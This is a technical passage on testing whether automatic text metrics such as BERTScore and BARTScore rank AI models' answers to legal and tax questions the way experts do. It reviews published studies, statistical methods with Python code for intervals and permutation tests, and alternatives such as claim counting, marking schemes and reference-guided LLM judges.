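A metric's high correlation with experts on one kind of legal question may not carry over to another, even within the same legal system and with the same models. How much the models differ seems to affect the correlation more than answer length does.

Nagl and colleagues also had three reviewers grade each of 45 solutions to the new exam cases without knowing who or what had written it. The judge's grades correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. BERTScore was available only for the 15 solutions written by models. On those, it correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' average, compared with 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.64 for the judge. With so few solutions, BERTScore's correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85, which is too wide a range to rank the three.

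The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The paper also cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. Their highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. One lawyer's rating is therefore a noisy standard for judging a metric, and studies that average several ratings per answer test metrics more fairly.

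### A correlation over three models

*CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked models to draft the defence statement, facts, legal reasoning and judgment in Chinese court documents. Three legal experts rated 600 texts from three models, covering 50 cases and all four drafting tasks. The Spearman correlation with the expert ratings was 0.25 for BERTScore, 0.375 for ROUGE and 0.75 for an LLM judge (GPT-4o). Because the ratings cover only three models, they provide very little evidence about how well the metrics rank models.

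These values look like averages of four Spearman coefficients, one per task, each computed from a ranking of only three models. With three models and no ties, the coefficient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so an average over four tasks must be a multiple of 0.125, as all three published values are. Ranking the models by their published averages in each task also reproduces the judge's 0.75 exactly. The same calculation gives 0.125 for BERTScore, which differs from its published value, probably because the published averages cover all 500 cases and not only the 50 that the experts saw.

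If that is how Li and colleagues calculated the figures, the gap between BERTScore and ROUGE is equivalent to swapping two adjacent models in the ranking for one task. The judge's lead is larger, but it is also based on four rankings of three models that the experts scored similarly. For example, the experts' average scores for defence statements were 4.76, 4.66 and 4.16 out of 10.

In the full comparison of nine models, two older ones trained specially on Chinese law, LexiLaw and ChatLaw, came last in all four tasks, both on BERTScore and with the judge. BERTScore identified the models that couldn't do the work at all, but was much less reliable in ordering the rest.

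### Synonyms that change the law

BERTScore accepts synonyms, which is an advantage over word counting in ordinary text, but in law a synonym may have a different meaning. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "automobile" and "vehicle" in Quebec. An automobile is moved by mechanical force, whereas a vehicle may also be moved by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Swapping these words in an answer could change who has insurance cover, yet an encoder would rate them as highly similar.

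In one study, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote 297 passages from French-language insurance forms in simpler French, and five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite kept the legal meaning. On about 90 test pairs, BERTScore's F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the average rating, the highest of the seven existing metrics tested. With that many pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 to 0.61. BERTScore's score was higher than the students' rating in 82% of the pairs.

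This is one of the better results for BERTScore on legal text, even though the encoder was English and the sentences were French. But the task is rewriting one to five sentences, which is close to the paraphrases and translations BERTScore was designed for. The students also agreed very little with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so their average rating is an unreliable standard.

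Beauchemin and colleagues also repeated the test after adding pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, and BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94. The added pairs were so easy that almost any metric would have ordered them correctly, so the 0.94 alone greatly overstates how well BERTScore captures legal meaning.

Their own metric, a French encoder trained on the students' ratings, reached 0.74 without the added pairs. Its training and test data were the same kind of insurance text, so it may do worse on a statute or a court judgment.

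### Rewarding imitation of the reference

A model can also raise its BERTScore by learning to write like the reference. The US Supreme Court publishes an official summary, called a syllabus, with each decision. A Court attorney writes it and the Justices approve it, so it is about as authoritative as a reference can be. In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) collected 25,600 opinions with their syllabuses. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on several thousand of these pairs and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo on 622 others.

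Training raised Mistral's BERTScore F1 from 54.0 to 65.1, just above GPT-4 Turbo's 64.6. Second- and third-year law students then read opinions from 33 cases and ranked five summaries of each without knowing their sources, producing 57 rankings. They usually ranked GPT-4's summaries above Mistral's, which contained invented facts and wrong citations of earlier cases.

The students often preferred GPT-4's summaries to the official syllabuses as well, though not on factual correctness. BERTScore can't reflect this preference, because no summary can score higher than a copy of the syllabus. Every reference-based metric lowers a candidate's score for differing from the reference, even when experts prefer the candidate. Still, the syllabuses' greater accuracy is a reason to use them as references.

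Heddaya and colleagues also tried BARTScore but left it out of their main analysis. Its scores depend on how closely a text resembles what the scoring model was trained on, so they expected it to be unreliable for comparing a model trained on syllabuses with models that weren't. The same concern applies whenever only one of the ranked models was trained on texts like the references, such as a model that a tax office trained on its own published replies.

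In this study, G-Eval, an LLM judge that uses GPT-4 to score summaries, agreed with the students no better than the older metrics did.

### The evidence on tax

None of these studies compares BERTScore or BARTScore with ratings by tax professionals. Hu and colleagues used both metrics on Chinese tax questions but collected human ratings only to choose their prompts.

The closest evidence is the tax part of the Colombian benchmark, which has 92 questions: 22 multiple choice, 66 that ask for a short text and 4 case problems. Manrique and colleagues report BERTScore only as an average over all ten areas of law, not for tax alone. If the expert check sampled the areas in proportion to their free-text questions, about 30 of its 323 answers concerned tax, or two per model.

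The legal results apply only partly to tax. In the contract study, the model was given the contract, and most errors were omissions. A model that answers a tax question from memory can get the current rate, threshold or year wrong while using the right vocabulary. Citations of provisions cause the same difficulty in both fields. Both metrics handled figures poorly in the tests with deliberate errors, so there is little reason to expect either to agree better with tax advisers than with lawyers.

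Even a good metric may also correlate weakly with expert ratings on tax questions if those ratings vary little. The 15 models did relatively well on the Colombian multiple-choice questions about tax, averaging 0.80 accuracy, against 0.71 for administrative law. If current models also get most free-text tax questions right, the experts' ratings will cluster near the top of the scale, as the lawyers' ratings did for contracts.

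Even careful reviewers can miss a wrong figure in a tax question. One Colombian multiple-choice question, on the penalty for correcting a tax return late, included the option "thirty percent (10%)". Only one of the 15 models chose the option marked as correct, and Manrique and colleagues found the mistake when they examined the hardest questions. A similar error in a reference answer would lower the scores of models that got the figure right.

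A tax expert would catch some errors that the metrics might miss. One of the ten hardest free-text questions asks what Colombia's Council of State, the highest administrative court, decided in a 2024 ruling on foreign taxes. According to the reference answer, a taxpayer who has paid tax abroad on income from a Colombian source may deduct it as an expense but may not credit it against Colombian income tax. The 15 models averaged 0.10 on judged correctness for this question. An answer that allowed the credit but not the deduction would use almost the same words as the reference and be wrong on both points.

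## How to test a metric on your own questions

How well BERTScore ranked models varied with the type of question even within German law, and no study has checked either metric against tax professionals' ratings. An evaluator therefore has to test the metrics on questions like those the chosen model will answer. Testing five models on 100 questions, with every fifth answer rated twice, requires 600 expert ratings, or about 60 hours at six minutes each.

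### Write down what counts as correct

Before anyone reads an answer, the evaluator writes a page of rules for the raters. The rules set which date's law applies, which errors make an answer incorrect, and how to treat true statements that are missing from the reference. For tax questions, a workable rule is that an answer is incorrect if any statement in it would lead a reader to file, pay or register wrongly. Under that rule, Answer B on sales tax fails, and Answers A and C pass.

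If raters can't mark completeness separately, some will lower the correctness mark for omissions and others won't. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* advises asking raters only one question, because two sets of results can be confusing. Xian and colleagues asked two questions, one about correctness and one about informativeness. Two marks suit law and tax better, as long as the evaluator decides in advance to base the ranking on correctness.

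### Choose the questions and the models

The evaluator draws a random sample of real questions, with each topic in proportion to its share of them, and leaves out any that someone used to write the prompts. If the models get nearly everything right, as they did on the contract questions in the LeMAJ study, the evaluator should add harder questions. Planting errors in the answers instead would be worse, because those errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

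The number of questions depends on how close the models are. Suppose the experts give two models different verdicts on a share $d$ of the questions, and the models' shares of correct answers differ by $g$. Over $n$ questions, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

If $d$ is 0.20 and the models get 82% and 74% right, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 4.4 points on 100 questions, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17. It takes about 120 questions for the interval to exclude zero, or about 1,900 if the gap is 2 points. Even with 1,900 questions, the interval would exclude zero in only about half of samples if the true gap were 2 points.

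The metrics take very little compute to run, so they should score every available question, including those the experts never see. Deutsch and colleagues tested this approach in 2022 on news summaries. People had judged 100 summaries per system, but the full test set had 11,490 articles. Averaging the metric's scores over all the articles made the confidence intervals around the model-level correlations 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% narrower on the other.

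The test needs at least five ranked models, which *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* also recommends. With four models there are 24 possible orders, so even a metric that matches the experts' order perfectly has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff. With five there are 120 orders, and the p-value for a perfect match is 0.017.

Most of the models should be serious candidates for the job, including some that are close in quality. The evaluator doesn't yet know which ones are good, but can take the best configuration from each developer. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which tests an automatic way of grading reports, similarly kept only the system that each competing team had marked as its highest priority. The full version of the method ranked the remaining 12 systems about as well as it had ranked the whole field. Its weaker variants did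 worse on the whole field than on the 12, possibly because some teams had submitted several nearly identical systems.

### Run three cheap checks first

A metric that fails these checks may not be worth the cost of expert ratings.

In the first test, the evaluator takes 50 questions that two models both answered correctly and introduces one error into one of the two answers, such as a wrong tax rate, "if" in place of "unless", or a wrong article number. The metric passes if it scores the edited answer below the other model's correct answer. A drop in the edited answer's own score isn't enough, because almost any edit lowers it slightly. A metric that ignored the edits would pass on about half the questions, with only about a 3% chance of passing on 32 or more of the 50. The three kinds of edit need separate pass rates, since wrong figures were among the hardest errors to detect in the published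 edit tests.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) replaces human ratings with synthetic data to validate metrics. On question answering in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, the resulting ranking of metrics often correlated above 0.9 with the ranking based on human judgments. The results for summaries and translation varied more. One high correlation for translation into Ukrainian was partly an artifact, because ROUGE's default tokenizer discards Cyrillic letters, which made ROUGE easy to rank last. Tests on synthetic errors can therefore screen out a bad metric, but they are weak evidence that a metric will rank good models correctly.

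The second check is to plot scores against answer length. An evaluator can use five length groups, as Xian and colleagues did, but plot each model separately so that a weak model with long answers doesn't distort the results. The evaluator can add the experts' marks when they arrive. If BERTScore falls as answers get longer and the experts' marks don't, the metric is penalizing length that the experts accept.

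The third test is to count the answers and references that exceed each scoring model's input limit, then rank the models again using only the questions where every answer and reference fits. If the order changes, the full ranking depends partly on truncation, and the evaluator needs to recompute the scores passage by passage.

### Have experts score blind

The experts see the question, the reference and one answer at a time, in random order and without the model's name or any metric score. Each expert should rate all the models' answers to a given question. If experts rate different models and one is stricter, the difference in strictness will look like a difference between the models.

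People who wrote the reference answer to a question are poor judges of other answers to it, because they already have a particular solution in mind. Nagl and colleagues had the reference writers grade the German exam solutions, but left those grades out when measuring agreement.

A second expert rates some of the answers without seeing the first expert's marks. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users disagree with them. One expert labelled 320 responses and another labelled 100 of the same ones. On the main label, Cohen's kappa was 0.54 between the two experts and 0.52 between an LLM judge and the first expert. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the labels, but without the second expert, the 0.52 would have looked like a failure of the judge.

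Kappa corrects the share of matching verdicts $p_o$ for the share $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two experts agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each marks half the answers as correct, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each marks 85% as correct, $p_e$ is 0.745 and kappa is 0.61. Since most answers on law and tax may be correct, the evaluator should report raw agreement as well as kappa.

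The evaluator can also calculate how much disagreement between experts limits a metric's correlation with their grades. The three blind reviewers in the German study had a pooled reliability of 0.84, where 1 would mean that differences between reviewers caused none of the variation in grades. That implies a reliability of about 0.64 for a single reviewer. The highest correlation to expect from a metric is roughly the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.92 with the average of three reviewers' grades and 0.80 with one reviewer's grades.

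### Compute the correlations

The evaluator now has two kinds of scores for the same answers and computes each metric's answer-level and model-level correlations. This invented example has five models. Both columns combine precision and recall, so the metrics' scoring directions match.

| Model | Experts: correct answers | BERTScore F1 | BARTScore F score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 82% | 0.868 | −2.44 |
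| S | 80% | 0.874 | −2.41 |
| T | 77% | 0.865 | −2.52 |
| U | 74% | 0.871 | −2.49 |
| V | 41% | 0.842 | −3.10 |

Five models make ten pairs. BERTScore reverses three of them (R and S, R and U, T and U), so Kendall's coefficient is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. BARTScore reverses two (R and S, T and U), which gives 0.6. Each reversed pair lowers the coefficient by 0.2, so the difference between the metrics comes from one pair, R and U.

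A coefficient of 0.4 is weak evidence of agreement when you rank only five models, because 29 of the 120 possible orders do at least as well. A random order would reach at least 0.4 about 24% of the time and at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

The share of pairs in the right order equals $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's coefficient. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, show how coarse both measures are. In one competition with 14 translation systems, and therefore 91 pairs, 21 metrics had only 11 different scores between them. Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, compares confidence instead of counting each pair as right or wrong. For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, it takes the p-value for "$i$ is better than $j$" from the human ratings, $p^h_{ij}$, and from the metric, $p^m_{ij}$, and averages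 over the pairs:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}|\right)$$

If the experts barely prefer R to S ($p^h$ = 0.26) and the metric ranks S higher ($p^m$ = 0.85), the pair scores 0.41 instead of zero. A metric therefore loses less credit for reversing two models that the experts can hardly tell apart.

The choice of correlation coefficient can change which metric looks best. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), one translation metric ranks 6th by Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients and 11th by Spearman's on the same data. The evaluator should choose the coefficient before seeing the results.

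### Why one bad model flatters a metric

Model V is far worse than the others, and both metrics put it last. Those four easy pairs account for most of the agreement.

| | All five models | Without V |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, Kendall | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, Pearson | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| BARTScore, Kendall | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| BARTScore, Pearson | 0.99 | 0.70 |

If a report gave only BERTScore's Pearson correlation of 0.95, the metric would look excellent, even though its ranking of the four serious candidates is unrelated to the experts' ranking. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found the same problem in real data in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Among 22 English-to-German translation systems, a metric that compares translations with the source text had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Removing two outlying systems lowered the correlation to −0.01.

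To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues subtract the median human score from each model's score and divide by 1.483 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median. They discard any model whose result is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median is 77 and the distances are 5, 3, 0, 3 and 36, with a median of 3. V's result is −36/(1.483 × 3), or −8.1, so it is discarded. The other models are all within 1.2 of zero. But discarding outliers can hide a real failure, such as a metric that scores a terrible model highly, so the evaluator should report the correlation both with and without them.

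Small groups of similar models have the opposite problem, because correlations computed on them are very unstable. For German-to-English translation, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but at −1 on the top four. The 0.04 and 0.70 in the table are no more reliable. You can instead count only the closest pairs among all the systems, as Deutsch and colleagues did with BERTScore. ROUGE did even worse than BERTScore on that test. Published summarization systems typically improved on earlier ones by about 0.5 ROUGE points. On pairs at most that far apart, ROUGE's agreement with people was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.00 on the other.

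Pooling outputs from different models can inflate answer-level correlations too. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.53 for four metrics when it pools about 56,000 outputs from ten systems. The correlations were near zero within each of the two strongest systems, which had about 5,600 outputs each. An evaluator should therefore compute the answer-level correlation within each model as well as over all answers.

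### Put intervals around the correlations

A correlation from 100 questions and five models is only an estimate of what other questions and models would give. Bootstrapping measures the uncertainty in this estimate. The program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputes the correlation. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

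Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested whether to resample the questions (in their case, the articles to summarize), the models, or both. They split the models and articles of three datasets into random halves, computed a 95% interval for one metric from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times. With a good method, the interval should contain the correlation about 95% of the time. The table shows how often it did for model-level Pearson correlations. It also includes the Fisher transformation, a textbook formula that assumes normally distributed scores.

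| Method | 58 models, 48 inputs | 16 models, 100 inputs | 25 models, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample models only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Fisher transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Resampling only the questions gives intervals that are much too narrow if you want to use the metric on other models. Resampling both the questions and the models works best, but the intervals are wide. For one version of ROUGE on the dataset with 16 models, the interval for Kendall's coefficient ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which means the metric could be ordering anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the pairs of models wrongly.

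In the five-model example, resampling the models alone gives BERTScore's correlation of 0.4 an interval from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. The interval reaches −1 because about 3% of samples contain only a pair of models that BERTScore ranks in the wrong order. Five models are enough to detect a metric that fails badly, but too few to establish that a metric is good.

Drawing single answers gives narrower intervals because there are more answers than questions, but answers to the same question aren't independent. The program should therefore draw whole questions with all their answers.

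### Test whether one metric is better

Even when the intervals of the two metrics overlap, one may be reliably better, because both scored the same answers. Williams' test takes this into account. Its null hypothesis is that both metrics have the same true correlation with the human ratings. Let $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$ be the two metrics' correlations with the ratings, $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other, and $n$ the number of data points. Then

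$$t = (r_{13}-r_{23})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{13}+r_{23})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1-r_{12}^2-r_{13}^2-r_{23}^2+2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}$$

and the evaluator looks up $t$ with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. Suppose that over 500 answers BARTScore correlates with the experts' marks at 0.28 and BERTScore at 0.20. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.6, $t$ is 2.08 and the two-sided p-value is 0.04. If they correlate at only 0.3, $t$ is 1.57 and the p-value is 0.12. The same gap is more convincing between similar metrics, because less of it can come from unrelated noise.

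Williams' test is common in machine translation, and *DiffScore* uses it to compare its metric with BARTScore. But it assumes normally distributed scores, and it can miss real differences when the correlations are moderate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested this weakness by comparing ROUGE with weakened copies that scored only some of each summary's words. At model level, Williams' test almost never detected the difference. On a translation dataset where metrics correlated with human judgments at about 0.9, it found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When the researchers shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found three.

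A permutation test was the most sensitive of the three methods they compared. The program puts both metrics on the same scale. In each of 1,000 rounds, it swaps the two metrics' scores for each answer with 50% probability and recomputes the difference between their correlations. The p-value is the share of rounds in which this difference was at least as large as the original difference. The code below computes the interval and the p-value at model level, using only the questions that experts rated.

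```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import kendalltau
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

# X, Y: metric scores; Z: expert marks
# one row per model, one column per question
def corr(X, Z):
    return kendalltau(X.mean(axis=1), Z.mean(axis=1))[0]

def interval(X, Z, rounds=1000):
    n, m = X.shape
    out = []
    for _ in range(rounds):
        i = rng.integers(n, size=n)    # models
        j = rng.integers(m, size=m)    # questions
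        out.append(corr(X[i][:, j], Z[i][:, j]))
    return np.nanpercentile(out, [2.5, 97.5])

def p_value(X, Y, Z, rounds=1000):     # is X better than Y?
    X = (X - X.mean()) / X.std()
    Y = (Y - Y.mean()) / Y.std()
    gap = corr(X, Z) - corr(Y, Z)
    hits = 0
    for _ in range(rounds):
        swap = rng.random(X.shape) < 0.5
        Xs, Ys = np.where(swap, Y, X), np.where(swap, X, Y)
        hits += corr(Xs, Z) - corr(Ys, Z) >= gap
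    return hits / rounds
```

This version of the test is one-sided. An evaluator who had no reason to expect X to win should compare absolute differences instead, as Gao and colleagues do. In their tests, model-level correlations were the worst at distinguishing between metrics. With few models, the test will therefore usually detect a difference only at answer level, if at all. A metric that does better at answer level may still rank the models worse.

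### Decide

When the two metrics disagree about which model is better, the evaluator should first make sure that a higher score means a better answer in both, then check whether answer length or truncation explains the disagreement. If it remains, the evaluator should go by the experts' marks. Without such marks, the evaluator should report that the metrics don't show which model is better. Picking the metric that gives the expected winner, or averaging the two, hides the disagreement.

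When the metrics agree with each other but not with the experts, the experts' ranking takes precedence, provided they agree reasonably well among themselves. Both metrics reward closeness to the same reference, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The next step is to read the answers on which the metrics and the experts disagree. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* suggests sorting the answers into thirds by human rating, then reading the answers in the best third that the metric scored lowest and those in the worst third that it scored highest. Five or ten cases can be enough to show a pattern. If the references are wrong or out of date, the evaluator corrects them and scores the answers again. Otherwise, the metric is unsuitable for these questions.

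If the interval around the gap between two models includes zero, the result is a tie. Thompson and colleagues test for this with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores on each question and checks how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. In the example, S leads R by 0.006 on BERTScore. If the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval over 100 questions runs from −0.014 to 0.026. Over 2,000 questions it runs from 0.002 to 0.010, so the result is no longer a tie. But the experts slightly prefer R, so adding questions can make it clearer which model scores higher on the metric without showing which model is better.

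All three rankings put V last, so the evaluator can drop it. The evaluator needs a different kind of evidence to rank the other four. Deutsch and colleagues recommended in 2022 that people compare similar systems directly, instead of rating a wide range of systems one by one. Here, the experts would compare pairs of answers from R and S to new questions. If they still can't tell which system is better, the evaluator can choose on price, speed or data protection.

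### What to report

A reader can't judge or repeat a ranking based on either metric without the following:

- The scoring model, with its version, layer and settings, and any prompts or rescaling.
- The scoring direction, with precision and recall shown separately.
- The references, including who wrote and checked them, how many there are per question, and the date of the law they reflect.
- The input limit, and the share of each model's answers and of the references that exceeded it.
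- The median length of each model's answers relative to the references.
- The number of questions, the spread of scores for each model, and the number of empty or failed answers.
- For any claim that the metric agrees with people, the number of models and raters, the raters' agreement, the type of correlation, and an interval that states whether it resamples questions, models or both.

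## How to score the facts directly

When neither metric passes the test, the evaluator can check the facts in each answer instead of its resemblance to the reference. Four practical ways to do this are counting claims, marking with an expert's scheme, matching figures and citations, and using an LLM judge that sees the reference. All four can catch the wrong threshold in the sales tax example.

| | Answer A (correct paraphrase) | Answer B (wrong threshold) | Answer C (long, correct) |
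|---|---|---|---|
| Reference claims covered / contradicted | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Points in a five-point scheme | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Figures | 40,000 | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| Verdict of a competent judge | correct | incorrect | correct |

### Counting claims

The evaluator splits the reference into claims that each make sense alone. The sales tax reference has two: a trader with yearly turnover below 40,000 need not register, and she loses this exemption if she sells abroad. An expert checks the split once. A language model then reads each candidate answer and marks every claim as covered, contradicted or missing. If the reference has $n$ claims, and the answer covers $c$ and contradicts $k$ of them, then

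$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{Contradiction} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Answer B has a coverage of 0.5 and a contradiction rate of 0.5. An answer that left out the threshold would have the same coverage but a contradiction rate of zero, so the evaluator should report both numbers.

With direct fact scoring, an error lowers the score by the same amount however long the answer is. If the reference has ten claims, a false threshold lowers coverage by a tenth whether the answer has 60 words or 600.

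The main weakness is that the count leaves out anything the reference doesn't mention. If Answer C ended with a false filing deadline, it would still cover two claims and contradict none. To catch this, the evaluator has to split the candidate answer too, as LeMAJ does, and check its claims against the law. The way the reference is split also sets the weights, so dividing the rule on sales abroad into three claims makes it count three times as much as the threshold.

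With five models, 100 questions and eight claims per reference, checking each claim separately takes 4,000 short calls to a language model. Putting all the claims for an answer into one prompt cuts this to 500.

### Marking schemes

In a marking scheme, an expert assigns points to each claim. The five-point scheme in the table gives one point for stating that small traders are exempt, two for the threshold and two for the exception. Answer B loses only the two points for the threshold, so it scores 60%, which would pass many exams. Partial credit suits exams, which test how much a student knows, better than it suits advice. An evaluator who cares about advice can cap the score at, say, one point for any answer that would lead the reader to register, file or pay wrongly. The Thai Bar Council's official scheme, which runs from 0 to 10, gives an answer with the wrong conclusion at most 4, however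 good its reasoning.

The most detailed example in tax is SteuerEx, a benchmark that Wind, Sopa and colleagues built from German university tax exams (*SteuerLLM*, 2026). Its 115 questions have 752 separately marked statements, each worth 0.5 to 13 points. Tax law experts at the university reviewed the questions, solutions and marking schemes. GPT-4o grades one statement at a time. It receives the question, the full solution, the model's answer, the statement and its maximum points, and returns the points awarded with a one-sentence reason. A model's score is the share it earns of the 1,035.5 available points. For 17 models, this takes almost 12,800 gradings.

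The models scored between 5% and 39%, which separates them much more clearly than the BERTScore averages in earlier sections. Students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject. However, some questions can carry far more points than others. The four income tax questions carry 189 points, while the 44 corporate tax questions carry 234.5, so one badly graded income tax answer can noticeably change a model's total.

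Three people with a background in tax checked the grading. They gave identical points on only three of the 20 statements that all three marked, and their reliability was 0.367, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's points had a Kendall correlation of 0.718 with the human points on 59 statements. Wind and colleagues describe this as agreement with the graders' average, but at least 39 of the 59 statements had only one grader. The sample also contained extra statements with partial credit, which are the hardest to mark, so agreement on the rest may be higher.

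In *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, Nagl (2026) surveys the field and reports that a grading scheme written for the specific question improves LLM judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else. Nagl, who was also first author on the German exam study in an earlier section, adds that studies rarely report how well the human graders agreed with each other.

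German exam law also bars examiners from marking a defensible alternative solution as wrong and from penalizing the same error twice. Any scoring scheme should settle whether to follow each rule. Suppose a model wrongly gives the registration threshold as 90,000, then answers that a trader with a turnover of 60,000 need not register. The second answer follows correctly from the first, so an examiner would deduct points only once. For an evaluator choosing a tax assistant, however, the second answer is the harmful one, so the scheme has to say whether to penalize it too. Nagl found no study that tested automatic graders on either problem.

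Judges fill gaps in a marking scheme in their own ways. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers with the Bar Council's scheme. They agreed closely on ten. The other five answered a question for which the scheme doesn't say how to mark a correct conclusion that omits the decisive provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the higher range, and none reproduced the third examiner's strict reading. If an evaluator's experts take the strict view, they need to write it into the scheme, because adding more LLM judges won't produce it.

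This method mostly takes expert time. If an expert needs 20 minutes to write the scheme for each question, 100 questions take about 33 hours. Adding another model to the comparison doesn't add to this work, whereas with expert ratings it means more answers to rate.

### Matching figures and provisions

A few lines of code can extract the figures from both texts and compare them:

```python
import re
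def figures(text):
    return set(re.findall(r"\d+(?:[.,]\d+)*", text))

missing = figures(reference) - figures(candidate)
extra   = figures(candidate) - figures(reference)
```

For Answer B, `missing` contains 40,000 and `extra` contains 90,000. For Answers A and C, both sets are empty. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

The code also treats "40.000", "40k" and "forty thousand" as different from "40,000", so the evaluator needs to convert all figures to one format first. It wrongly flags an answer that correctly converts the yearly threshold into a monthly one, and it passes "A trader with turnover above 40,000 need not register", which reverses the rule. The result is therefore more useful as a list of answers to read than as a score.

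Even simple string matching can beat BERTScore when the answer is a single fact. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) compared automatic scores with human verdicts on short factual answers by four models to questions from four datasets. Exact matching, which accepted any answer containing the reference string, agreed with people better than BERTScore did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. It rejected too many correct answers, while BERTScore usually accepted too many wrong ones.

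Cited provisions need a similar comparison. An expert lists the sections that a correct answer depends on, and the program computes the share of the model's citations that are on the list (precision), the share of the list that the model cites (recall), and their F1. If the list has three sections and the answer cites five, including all three, precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. None of the three sales tax answers cites a provision, so this check can't rank them.

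*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports this citation score alongside a grade on the Thai Bar Council's scheme. The benchmark has 1,670 cases from three Thai courts. Three LLM judges grade each answer, and the final grade is the median. The benchmark doesn't add the two scores because the judges already see the citations, so a sum would count them twice.

Separate scores also reveal errors that the citation score doesn't detect. In one experiment, 13 models received the text of the correct sections, either as of the date of the court's decision or as of today. In the 428 cases where an amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, today's text lowered the grade by 0.45 points out of 10 but the citation F1 by only 0.04, because the section number is usually the same in both versions. For example, if an amendment raised the sales tax threshold in a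 section from 30,000 to 40,000, an answer with the old figure would still cite the right section. Among answers by the same model, citations explained only 13% of the differences in grades.

Tax evaluators should take particular care with dates. Of the 113 tax cases in *NitiBench+*, only 18 rest entirely on provisions that have not changed since the decision. Every reference, scheme and list of provisions therefore needs a date, and someone has to recheck it when the law changes.

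With a database of legislation, a program can also find citations of provisions that don't exist. When models answered from memory in *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of those it cited. A real provision can still be the wrong one to cite, which was the problem with most of the incorrect citations in the Colombian benchmark.

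Court decisions are harder to check, because many countries have no complete database of them. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had a law graduate look up all 3,016 mentions of laws and precedents in 189 answers by three older models. The graduate found that 14.8% of the mentions of laws and 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false. An evaluator who can check only some citations by hand should start with the precedents.

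### A judge that sees the reference

A language model can also grade the whole answer at once. The prompt contains the question, the reference, the candidate answer, the raters' rule for correctness and, if possible, the text of the relevant provisions. The model returns a verdict with a short reason. The reference lets it catch Answer B's error by comparing 40,000 with 90,000. Otherwise, it would have to recall the threshold for that country and year.

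Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KoBLEX*, tested such a judge on questions about Korean law. GPT-4o received the question, the provisions, the reference and the answer. Its instructions were to penalize heavily any conclusion that differed in detail from the reference, and any answer that contradicted or omitted the provisions. It scored each answer ten times from 1 to 10, and the program combined the scores into a weighted sum. In one tax example, a decorator wanted the tax office to confirm a purchase. The answer left out the evidence the decorator had to supply and the minimum transaction value of 50,000 won, and it scored 2.53.

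The table shows the Pearson correlation of each score with human ratings.

| Score | Correlation with people |
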